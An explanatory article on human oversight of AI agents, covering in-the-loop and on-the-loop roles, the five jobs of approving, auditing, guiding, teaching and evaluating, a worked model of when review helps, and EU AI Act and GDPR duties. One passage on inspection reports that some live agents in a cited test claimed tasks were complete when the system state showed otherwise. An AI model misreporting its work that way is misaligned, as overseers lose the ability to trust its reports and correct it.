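# Human-in-the-loop roles in AI systems: oversight, compliance audits, decision refinement and evaluation

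## What "human in the loop" means

"Human in the loop" describes an arrangement in which a person takes part in operating or improving an AI system. In the narrow sense, the system waits for that person before it acts. The broad sense covers people who do very different work, such as a clerk who releases each payment a program has prepared and an annotator who labels photographs months before anyone uses the program trained on them.

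Agents have added to the confusion. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, usually over several steps, towards a goal that a person sets. Most current agents run on large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts a basic chatbot, which produces a single output in response to a query, with an agent, which carries out a series of steps that nobody has programmed one by one. A chatbot's wrong answer causes harm when someone relies on it, but an agent may mistakenly delete a file or move money before anyone reads about it.

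People use "human in the loop" to describe several different roles. Suppose an AI system, the example agent, decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 300 of them (3%) wrong, and a person needs 6 minutes to review one decision. A person could approve every decision, watch for odd ones, or check the records against the rules once a quarter. A person could also help with hard claims, correct past mistakes so that the agent improves, or estimate how often it makes mistakes.

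### Three lineages

Mitchell and colleagues find three older traditions behind the phrase as people now apply it to agents.

In aviation, the person's task is to prevent unintended harm. Engineers of automatic control used "loop" literally, to mean a control circuit. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of an early diagram by Sheridan and co-workers in which sensors feed a controller, the controller instructs actuators, and an extended circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram the whole system. Writers on cockpit automation soon noticed that a person could be in the control circuit and still lose track of events. Endsley and Kiris (1995) described the poor performance of operators who had fallen "out of the loop" in this second sense of no longer knowing what was happening. The concern now extends beyond aviation, and Mitchell and colleagues argue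 that overseeing AI agents itself degrades the overseer.

Writers on autonomous weapons gave the person a different task, to authorise a consequential act. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In a review of US policy, Human Rights Watch (2013) explained that the report uses "human-in-the-loop weapon" for a system, such as an armed drone, that can choose a target and use force only when a person orders it to. The US Department of Defense preferred the term "semi-autonomous weapon system". According to the blog Duck of Minerva, the 2012 report also distinguishes weapons with a human "on" the loop from those with a human "out of" the loop. The human command matters even if the machine never malfunctions, because it determines who made the decision.

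The third tradition comes from machine learning, where the person's role is to label and correct. In active learning, a system selects the examples it is least certain about and a person labels them. In machine teaching, an expert guides a model towards specific knowledge, which helps when data are scarce. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, "human-in-the-loop" often refers to this kind of interactive training. Wilson and colleagues accept that such training forms a loop, but add that it was not designed to provide oversight. A person's labels may improve later versions of the model, but they don't affect the decisions the current model makes in the meantime.

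With agents, one user combines the roles from these traditions. The user must prevent harm and authorise actions, and their clicks may also become training data. Sellers can then benefit from keeping the term vague. Wilson and colleagues coin "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for talk of a human in the loop that makes a system look as good as possible. They recommend asking whether the person acts during training or during decisions, what effect the person has, and what evidence there is of that effect. They also object to the loop metaphor because a decision system, unlike a robot, usually has no feedback from its output to its sources of information. That objection is weaker for agents, which act, read the result and act again, but the questions about effect and evidence still apply in full.

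### In the loop, on the loop, and AI in the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them, or change the process itself. Baum and Laux compare being in the loop to a gate and being on the loop to a switch.

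The test separates arrangements that look almost alike. On a well-known scale of automation, at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it proceeds. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind. An approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until a person allows, changes or refuses its proposed action. If the example agent has one, claims pile up while the reviewer is ill, whereas with a veto window they all go through.

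A person's position also depends on the process in question. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override it, but the driver may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand.

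That last possibility belongs to what they call anticipatory control, in which a person sets limits in advance and revises them based on how the system behaves. A person on the loop can also work synchronously, watching live with the ability to stop an output before it takes effect, or asynchronously, reviewing past operation to change future behaviour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the asynchronous category to tutors who read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. This feedback can improve later answers, but students have already read the ones under review.

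The effect of a person on the loop can be hard to show. When a watcher rightly lets a good output pass, the output is the same as it would have been without them. Baum and Laux insist that such watching still has value, because the watcher would have stopped a defective output. But a log without interventions looks the same whether or not the watcher was paying attention.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems described as human-in-the-loop are AI-in-the-loop, because the person decides and the AI advises. They compare a video recommender, which takes feedback from people but chooses what to show, with an AI assistant that advises a physician who is about to prescribe oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. The assistant suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may change the prescription, or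 keep it because the patient is in acute pain. The physician could still practice without the AI, but the recommender could not work without it.

These definitions conflict when a judge consults a risk score. Baum and Laux place the judge in the loop, since no ruling is issued without the judge. By Natarajan and colleagues' criterion, the AI is in the loop, since the judge holds the authority. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) instead defines the term by workload. It calls an arrangement human-in-the-loop if the AI does most of the work and a person validates it, even if the person checks every data point and so has the final say. Authority is the more useful criterion for agents, because the amount of work a person does doesn't determine whether they make the decision. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy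 in Agentic Workflows*, add that the arrangement can change over a system's life. Many systems start as advisers, and as they gain the ability to act, the person's role shrinks to exceptions and high-risk cases.

### The Dagstuhl framework

The label "human in the loop" describes a person's position but not what the person should do there. Researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and other fields addressed that question at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework and a template for documenting oversight.

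They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned and trained these people, so a user who happens to spot a mistake is not an overseer. To intervene, overseers must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to act on it.

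By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for an overseer to do this: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair does better than either alone. Harm reduction is the right standard, but it is hard to apply because it requires a comparison with the harm that would have occurred without the overseer. Gaube and colleagues list methods for evaluating oversight among the field's open problems.

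The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the organisation's rules and procedures. The oversight layer, built around the task layer, has its own task, people and organisation, and often its own software. Overseers receive information from the task layer, assess the risk, decide, and intervene, then monitor the effects. Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, and illustrate the division with an example from radiology.

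A hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions, estimates the probability of a bleed and moves urgent-looking scans up the radiologist's list. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to needless treatment. Suppose the tool begins to mistake harmless calcifications for fresh blood.

The radiologist who reports the scan provides real-time oversight. She compares the tool's flag with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, sees that the tool is wrong, overrides it and corrects the report. This protects the patient but does not prevent the same mistake on another patient's scan.

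Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and system designers are responsible for systemic oversight. In weekly or monthly reviews, or after an incident, they look at alert rates and clusters of overrides. They might find that false alarms began with a software update. They can have the tool recalibrated or retrained, restrict it to certain groups of patients, or suspend it. These reviews can reveal patterns that aren't visible from a single scan, but reviewers can miss a serious error when the average looks good.

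In compliance oversight, compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies check whether obligations are being met. They compare audit findings and incident reports with the tool's approved uses, its certified performance and the hospital's contracts. They can order retraining, restrict the tool's use or withdraw its certification. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance overseers in general as monitoring the task in real time, but in the radiology example the overseers act through periodic audits and after serious incidents. The radiology version fits the evidence they rely on much better.

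### Five jobs

The Dagstuhl definition covers work that reduces risk. A specialist who helps an agent turn an adequate answer into a good one falls outside it, as does an annotator who has no part in monitoring. Legal scholars have drawn up a wider list. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, include roles concerned with dignity, accountability and friction, and even a "warm body" role, alongside the correction of mistakes. A person can bear accountability for a system without altering one of its outputs. Where the purpose is to change what an agent does, or what an organisation knows about it, the work comes down to five jobs:

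- Approve or stop: a reviewer or operator, before an action takes effect or while the agent is working, decides whether the action goes ahead.
- Audit: someone outside the team that runs the agent, at set intervals or after an incident, compares the system and its records with stated requirements, and the findings change what the organisation must repair.
- Guide: a user or specialist, in the middle of a task, alters the agent's plan, choices or draft, and with them the result of that task.
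- Teach: reviewers or annotators, usually once a task is over, supply corrections, labels or ratings that developers use to change the agent's later behaviour.
- Evaluate: domain experts or trained raters, before release and on samples of later work, judge the agent's quality, which changes what the organisation knows when it decides whether to extend, limit or withdraw the agent.

The evaluator does not have to read every answer. In *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a system for testing agents, the expert sets the goals, priorities and scoring rules before an automated evaluation begins. The paper calls this role "human-on-the-bridge".

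One person often holds several of these jobs. The radiologist both uses the tool to make a diagnosis and oversees it. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who pursue their own goal with an agent while granting it permissions, checking its accuracy and judging the safety of its steps. Combining these jobs is logically possible, but Baum and Laux warn of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. A person whose approval keeps the work moving is part of the process and may lack the distance to criticise it. Where nobody else can do the real-time work, Baum and Laux recommend an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level, or a design that shows the person where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. Auditing is the exception among the five jobs, because people cannot audit their own approvals.

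Success also means something different in each job. Suppose people review all 10,000 of the example agent's monthly decisions, catching 40% of the errors and wrongly overturning 2% of the correct decisions. They overturn 120 wrong decisions and 194 correct ones, for a total of 314, or 3.1%. An evaluator who used that override rate to estimate the agent's error rate would come very close to the true 3%, but only by coincidence. As approvers, the reviewers do badly, because they let 180 errors through and introduce 194 new ones. They do even worse as teachers, because about 62% of their corrections would train the agent to make mistakes. An auditor who required only a human signature on every decision would find nothing wrong.

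## Choosing what the human is there to do

An organisation has to decide which harm a person should prevent before it decides where to put them. Wei You Pan, a field chief technology officer at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls. He accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for accountability even if people rarely intervene there. The law also sometimes requires a person, regardless of the organisation's own assessment.

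A human role should be designed around a more specific risk than "wrong decisions." The example agent might refuse a valid claim, pay a fraudulent one, or refuse claims from one region more often than from another. A reviewer who reads one file at a time can catch the refusal of a valid claim, but finding the regional pattern takes an auditor or evaluator who compares many decisions.

### Reversibility, speed and volume

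Which job to give the human depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how soon it takes effect, and how many such actions there are. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from IMDA, the Singapore government's digital economy agency, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can rebook after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change to a record may be hard to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

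A person should approve actions that are irreversible, rare and not urgent. If irreversible actions are too fast or too frequent for anyone to examine, requiring approval either creates a bottleneck or becomes a formality, so the organisation should restrict the agent beforehand or not let it take those actions at all. Where actions are reversible and numerous, the agent can proceed while people audit, evaluate and correct samples of its work. Guiding suits tasks where a knowledgeable user is already present and wants a better result.

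IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, sorted the work of its own IT helpdesk agent. Dayos scored every type of ticket on how serious a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. It proposes a fix and adjusts it until the requester is satisfied, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these tickets biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes and releases of software into live use.

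The case study reports savings on software licences but no error rates, so it illustrates how to sort actions without showing that the sorting worked. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, which looks doubtful because revoking someone's access doesn't undo what they have already read or copied. Whoever sorts the actions should ask whether they can reverse the consequences of each action as well as the action itself.

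### The five jobs compared

| Job | Purpose | Timing | Power over the single case | Power over the system | Independence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or stop | Keep a harmful action from taking effect | Before the action or while it runs | Full: allow, change, refuse or halt | Little, beyond pausing the agent | From anyone who gains when cases move faster |
| Audit | Establish whether the system and its records meet requirements | At set intervals or after an incident | Usually none, because the case is closed | Strong but indirect: findings oblige others to make repairs | Full, from those who build, run or approve |
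| Guide | Improve the result of the task in hand | During the task | Full, within the user's own task | None, unless someone saves the changes for later use | None |
| Teach | Improve the agent's later behaviour | Usually after the task | None | Gradual, through the developers who use the corrections | Enough to disagree with the agent's answer |
| Evaluate | Estimate how good the agent is | Before release and on later samples | None | Indirect, through decisions to extend, limit or withdraw the agent | From those who built the agent or taught it |

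None of these jobs gives a person full power over both individual cases and the system. An organisation that needs both therefore has to fill at least two jobs and connect them, for example by passing reviewers' refusals to the people who maintain the agent.

### Who should do which job

Gaube and colleagues break the overseer's needs into parts that an organisation can check one at a time. Overseers must receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill and willingness, and intervening must be practical given how often they will have to do it and how much effort it takes. The employer can undermine all of this with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. IMDA adds that people who have agents write software for them may lack the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust.

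For the example agent, a person who meets these conditions has handled claims, can open the whole file, has the 6 minutes a review takes, and may reverse a decision without asking a manager. That person should also be the only one responsible for the case at that point. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other.

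Some roles conflict when one person holds both. People who approve cases should not audit those approvals, because they would probably miss the same errors again. Similarly, reviewers whose corrections trained the agent should not evaluate it, because they would mark the mistakes it learned from them as correct. A manager whose targets depend on its output should not judge whether the agent performs well enough to extend its use.

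Other roles can be combined with little harm. A user who guides an agent through a draft can also approve the draft, and reviewers can pass their corrections on for training if someone else checks them first. IMDA describes one company that divides the work four ways: the owner of each use case is accountable for it, a technology risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the application, and subject specialists review and approve its output. A small organisation without four teams can have one department's reviewers audit a sample of another's approvals.

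### When review does more good than harm

A qualified reviewer with enough time can still make results worse. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, h the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Each reviewed decision then removes p·h errors on average and adds (1 − p)·f new ones. If every error costs L and every review costs c, review pays when

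L[p·h − (1 − p)·f] > c.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads fields from financial documents. Accepting a field that is correct with probability q has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Reviewing it has an expected loss of c + rL, where r is the probability that the field is still wrong afterwards. Review is therefore better when q is below 1 − r − c/L. The two conditions are the same if r includes errors that reviewers introduce, which the paper mentions as a practical complication.

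The example agent's figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the term for new errors. If reviewers check everything, p is 0.03, h is 0.40 and f is 0.02, so the bracket is 0.012 − 0.0194, or −0.0074. A negative bracket means that review does harm even if it costs nothing, and a higher loss per error increases the harm. The reviewers work 1,000 hours a month, roughly seven full-time jobs, and raise the number of errors from 300 to 374.

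Now suppose they review only the riskiest 1,000 cases, which contain 180 of the errors, so p is 0.18. With fewer files to get through, the reviewers catch 70% of these errors. They correct 126 and introduce about 16 new ones, which leaves about 190 errors in the whole caseload after 100 hours. The bracket is now 0.1096, so review is worthwhile if an error costs more than about nine times as much as a review. If the only cost of a review is 6 minutes of the reviewer's wages, that threshold is about 55 minutes of wages.

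Extending the review to the other 9,000 cases would undo some of this gain. They contain 120 errors (1.3%). Even if reviewers caught 70% of these errors, they would correct 84 and wrongly change about 178 correct decisions.

These results assume that all errors cost the same, that reviewers spoil correct decisions at the same rate in easy and hard cases, and that someone can tell in advance which cases are risky. Changing the figures shows which of them matter most:

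| Assumption changed | Errors left if people review everything | Errors left if people review the riskiest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 374 | 190 |
| Reviewers catch 40% in both arrangements | 374 | 244 |
| Reviewers catch 70% in both arrangements | 284 | 190 |
| Reviewers never overturn a correct decision | 180 | 174 |
| Reviewers catch 70% in both and never overturn a correct decision | 90 | 174 |
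| The risk ranking is no better than chance | 374 | 298 |

Most of the advantage comes from selecting which cases to review. Even if reviewers were no more attentive with the smaller set, 244 errors would remain. But if the ranking fails and the chosen 1,000 cases contain only 30 errors, the review achieves almost nothing.

Full review reduces errors if the agent is wrong in more than 4.8% of cases, if reviewers catch more than 65% of errors, or if they overturn fewer than 1.2% of correct decisions, with the other figures unchanged in each case. It also does more good than harm, before counting the cost of review, if the errors that reviewers catch are more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the ones they create. That could happen with claims, where a wrongful refusal may hurt a claimant far more than a small overpayment hurts the insurer. To leave fewer errors than selective review, reviewers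 of the full caseload would have to do much better, for example by catching 70% of errors everywhere and overturning fewer than about 0.9% of correct decisions. Full review would still take ten times the hours.

An organisation that guesses h and f can therefore get whatever answer it wants. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on agents, reran its analysis with different assumed success rates for human review, without changing the evidence about the agents. The maximum achievable reliability depended more on the assumed rate than on the agents' capability. Organisations need to measure both h and f, for instance by planting known errors among the reviewers' cases.

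Risk alone is also an imperfect basis for choosing which cases people should review. A claim may be very likely wrong because a document is missing, but a reviewer who also lacks the document can't correct it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much is at stake, and what the review costs. In its test on public data, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers when reviewers could check 20% of outputs. The fuller ranking did better on another measure across a range of review budgets, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

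### Review capacity and its price

The condition for review treats c as fixed, but while a reviewer reads one case, others wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this congestion. When reviewers are busier, a draft has to look riskier before it is worth checking. That threshold falls when errors are more serious or review is more effective. A rule that sends the right number of cases to reviewers this month may therefore send too many next month if they are busier.

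In software development, AI-assisted output can outgrow the capacity to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the product). By the end of the study, the number of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

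People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated tools reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

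Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to be accepted after it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people produced it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50% before agentic tools came into use, and then fell below 30%.

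At the company that He and colleagues studied, the drop in human review did not visibly damage the code. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes did not surge after AI-authored changes. Perhaps much of the lost review had caught little, or the automated reviewers made up for it. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain, and He and colleagues claim only that they found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no cap on spending for the tools. He and colleagues advise planning review capacity alongside output, setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer.

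*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar budget, with a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and each period. It also suggests reserving some decisions for people, so that they keep the skill they need to judge the agent's. Without a budget, a growing caseload first reduces the time spent on each case. If the example agent's caseload tripled and nobody hired more reviewers, each risky case would get 2 minutes instead of 6, and there would be no reason to expect a 70% catch rate.

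Reviewers' time can also dominate the cost of running an agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, against 20 to 25% for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The oversight figure, which Pan also quotes in his letter, leaves out fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance, so oversight's share of the total is smaller. It comes from McKinsey's own analysis, published without a method or sample. McKinsey also notes that token costs matter much more for tasks such as writing code. For customer onboarding, McKinsey would expect risk and business experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs. Selective review of the example agent, at 10% of cases, is at the bottom of that range.

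### Setting limits in advance

People who cannot review everything an agent does can instead decide beforehand what it may do. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach on philosophical grounds, using the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of delegating the work, but if she reads only periodic summaries, she may not learn of a harm until after it has happened.

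That argument rests on cost and delay, so faster or cheaper reviewers would weaken it. Baum and colleagues make another that would hold even if reviewers were perfect. Suppose the agent declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Someone who checked each refusal on its merits would have approved them all, but the research leader would object to the pattern.

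One proposal is for the person delegating a task to write down the terms before the agent starts. These cover the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions for handing over to a person. Human approval remains part of this scheme, because the agent has to stop and ask when a handover condition is met.

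Baum and colleagues accept the obvious objection that nobody can foresee every case. A rule that lets the agent decline unsolicited requests from journalists seems sensible, but it goes wrong when the journalist is a long-standing collaborator, and more careful drafting would still miss other exceptions. They therefore treat the terms as provisional. The research leader inspects what the agent did, finds commitments she had never written down, and revises the terms for the next round.

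Revising an agent's terms after inspecting its work is a sound approach if the user can tolerate the mistakes that show what to revise. A student whose meeting the agent declined can have another one next week, but if the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, no later revision will bring it back. The terms should therefore require approval for irreversible actions from the start.

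The wording of an agent's limits also affects how well they work in unexpected situations. A list of forbidden actions allows anything its author didn't think of, whereas a list of permitted actions blocks it. IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default when it is new and no approval policy covers it, or when the human supervisor is unreachable. A list of permitted actions still can't prevent harm from the actions it allows, such as declining a meeting, which most people would permit.

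Much therefore depends on inspection, which can fail. Baum and colleagues warn that written terms and regular reviews can satisfy a checklist without changing what the agent does. They also concede that the work will overwhelm a person who lacks the tools or time for it. In their scheme, the person who writes the terms also leads the inspection, which risks the same conflict as auditing one's own approvals, although they want the people affected by the agent to be able to challenge the result. Inspectors also need evidence that does not come from the agent. In a test of live agents that Baum and colleagues cite, some agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. They conclude that the organisation should postpone deployment if a system cannot meet their requirements for high-risk work.

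On balance, the argument favours limits as the default for frequent, reversible actions, with approval reserved for irreversible actions and cases that trigger a handover. The example agent already works under a limit of this kind, because the rule that sends the riskiest 1,000 cases to reviewers was written before the month began. If a new type of fraud appears among the 9,000 cases ranked as less risky, no reviewer will see it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a study of how to allocate scarce reviewer time in AI-assisted decisions such as academic peer review, recommends that people also fully review a random fraction of all cases. For the example agent, that sample would include some of those 9,000 cases, and the organisation would learn from any errors found there that the rule needs changing.

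## What the law requires of human oversight

In some cases the law fixes the person's role, so an organisation may have to put people somewhere other than where it has found that review reduces errors. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Data protection law in the EU and the UK, and new privacy rules in California, impose extra obligations when no person meaningfully reviews an important decision, so an organisation can avoid those obligations by having someone do so. Some laws also give people the right to have a human reconsider a machine's decision about them. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that the human must catch.

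### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, which it defines in Article 3 (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An insurer that builds and uses its own claims agent is both a provider and a deployer.

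The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The example agent would be on the list if it decided claims for public benefits, but might not be if it decided claims for a private insurer, because the only insurance uses on the 2024 list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

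Article 14 starts with the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) then lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

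- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers of the example agent would need to know that about 3% of its decisions are wrong, and which claims those tend to be.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system advises a person who makes the decision.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. Even among the example agent's riskiest 1,000 cases, 82% of the decisions are right, so a high risk rank is a reason to look closely at a claim and no proof of a mistake.
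- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. A claims reviewer needs a practical way to reopen a refusal.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. If an agent is halfway through issuing a payment, someone has to have decided beforehand what a safe state is.

Reviewers could have all of these abilities and still catch only 40% of the errors. Item (b) is the easiest to satisfy on paper, since a warning on the screen can make people aware of automation bias without helping them resist it. The word "effectively" in the design duty gives a regulator some grounds to object if review adds more errors than it removes, but Article 14 provides no measure of effectiveness.

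It also does not generally require an approval gate. In Baum and Laux's terms, a person on the loop can have all five abilities, because these do not require the system to wait for that person. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, reaches a similar view in a non-binding guide to the article. It considers human intervention in every decision cycle often impossible or undesirable, and calls for stricter verification and governance where people can exercise less oversight. But a gate still matters in one of its examples, where a faulty sensor in an insulin pump misreads a patient's blood, the AI proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it because no doctor has checked the prescription.

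Article 14(5) does impose a gate for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing, for instance, their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks let fewer false matches through. Suppose, borrowing the example agent's invented figures, that each verifier catches 70% of false matches and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones. Two people working independently would let through 9% of false matches instead of 30%, but would reject about 4% of true ones. If the second person simply follows the first, the share of false matches let through stays at 30%. There is a large exception to the two-person rule, because EU or national lawmakers can lift it in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum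 if they consider it disproportionate there.

Under Article 26 in the 2024 text, deployers have their own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. They must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Support ought to include time, though the article does not mention it, because a claims reviewer who has full authority but only 2 minutes for a file that takes 6 minutes to review is unlikely to use that authority well.

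The Act's record-keeping rules focus on the AI system rather than the people who review its work. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor its operation. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. The example agent's log could therefore comply without recording who reviewed a claim, how long they spent on it or what they changed.

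None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A draft technical standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to help providers demonstrate effective oversight in a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. The draft also covers logging and transparency. If the EU formally adopts the standard for this purpose, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. AESIA described the draft as still under development on 10 December 2025. Article 96 of the Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, and AESIA plans to revise its own guide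 as the standards and guidelines develop.

AESIA's guide lists "forced error" as a way to keep overseers aware. Mixing known errors into overseers' cases would do this and also make it possible to measure the share of errors they catch, which neither Article 12 nor Article 14 expressly requires.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

EU data protection law restricts decisions in which no person takes a meaningful part. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this principle to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing a person's behaviour. The EU extended the principle beyond the courts in 1995 and carried it into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

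Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, which many insurance claims contain.

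In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't avoid these conditions through token human involvement. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a decision can be unlawful even if the person affected never objects.

In SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on automated scores that one organisation produces and people at another use to make decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will meet their payment obligations and sells that score to lenders. It argued that it only prepared information and that the lender made the decision. On 7 December 2023, the Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, Article 22 would not have covered the agency, which knew how the score worked, and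 the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from a lender that might not know.

Under the judgment, how strongly the output influences the decision matters more than whether an employee is involved later in the process. If a supplier's agent recommended refusing a claim and the insurer's staff followed such recommendations almost automatically, the supplier might itself be making automated decisions. But the Court did not say how often staff must depart from a score before they stop drawing strongly on it. In a later case, C-203/22, it held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and can't use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse.

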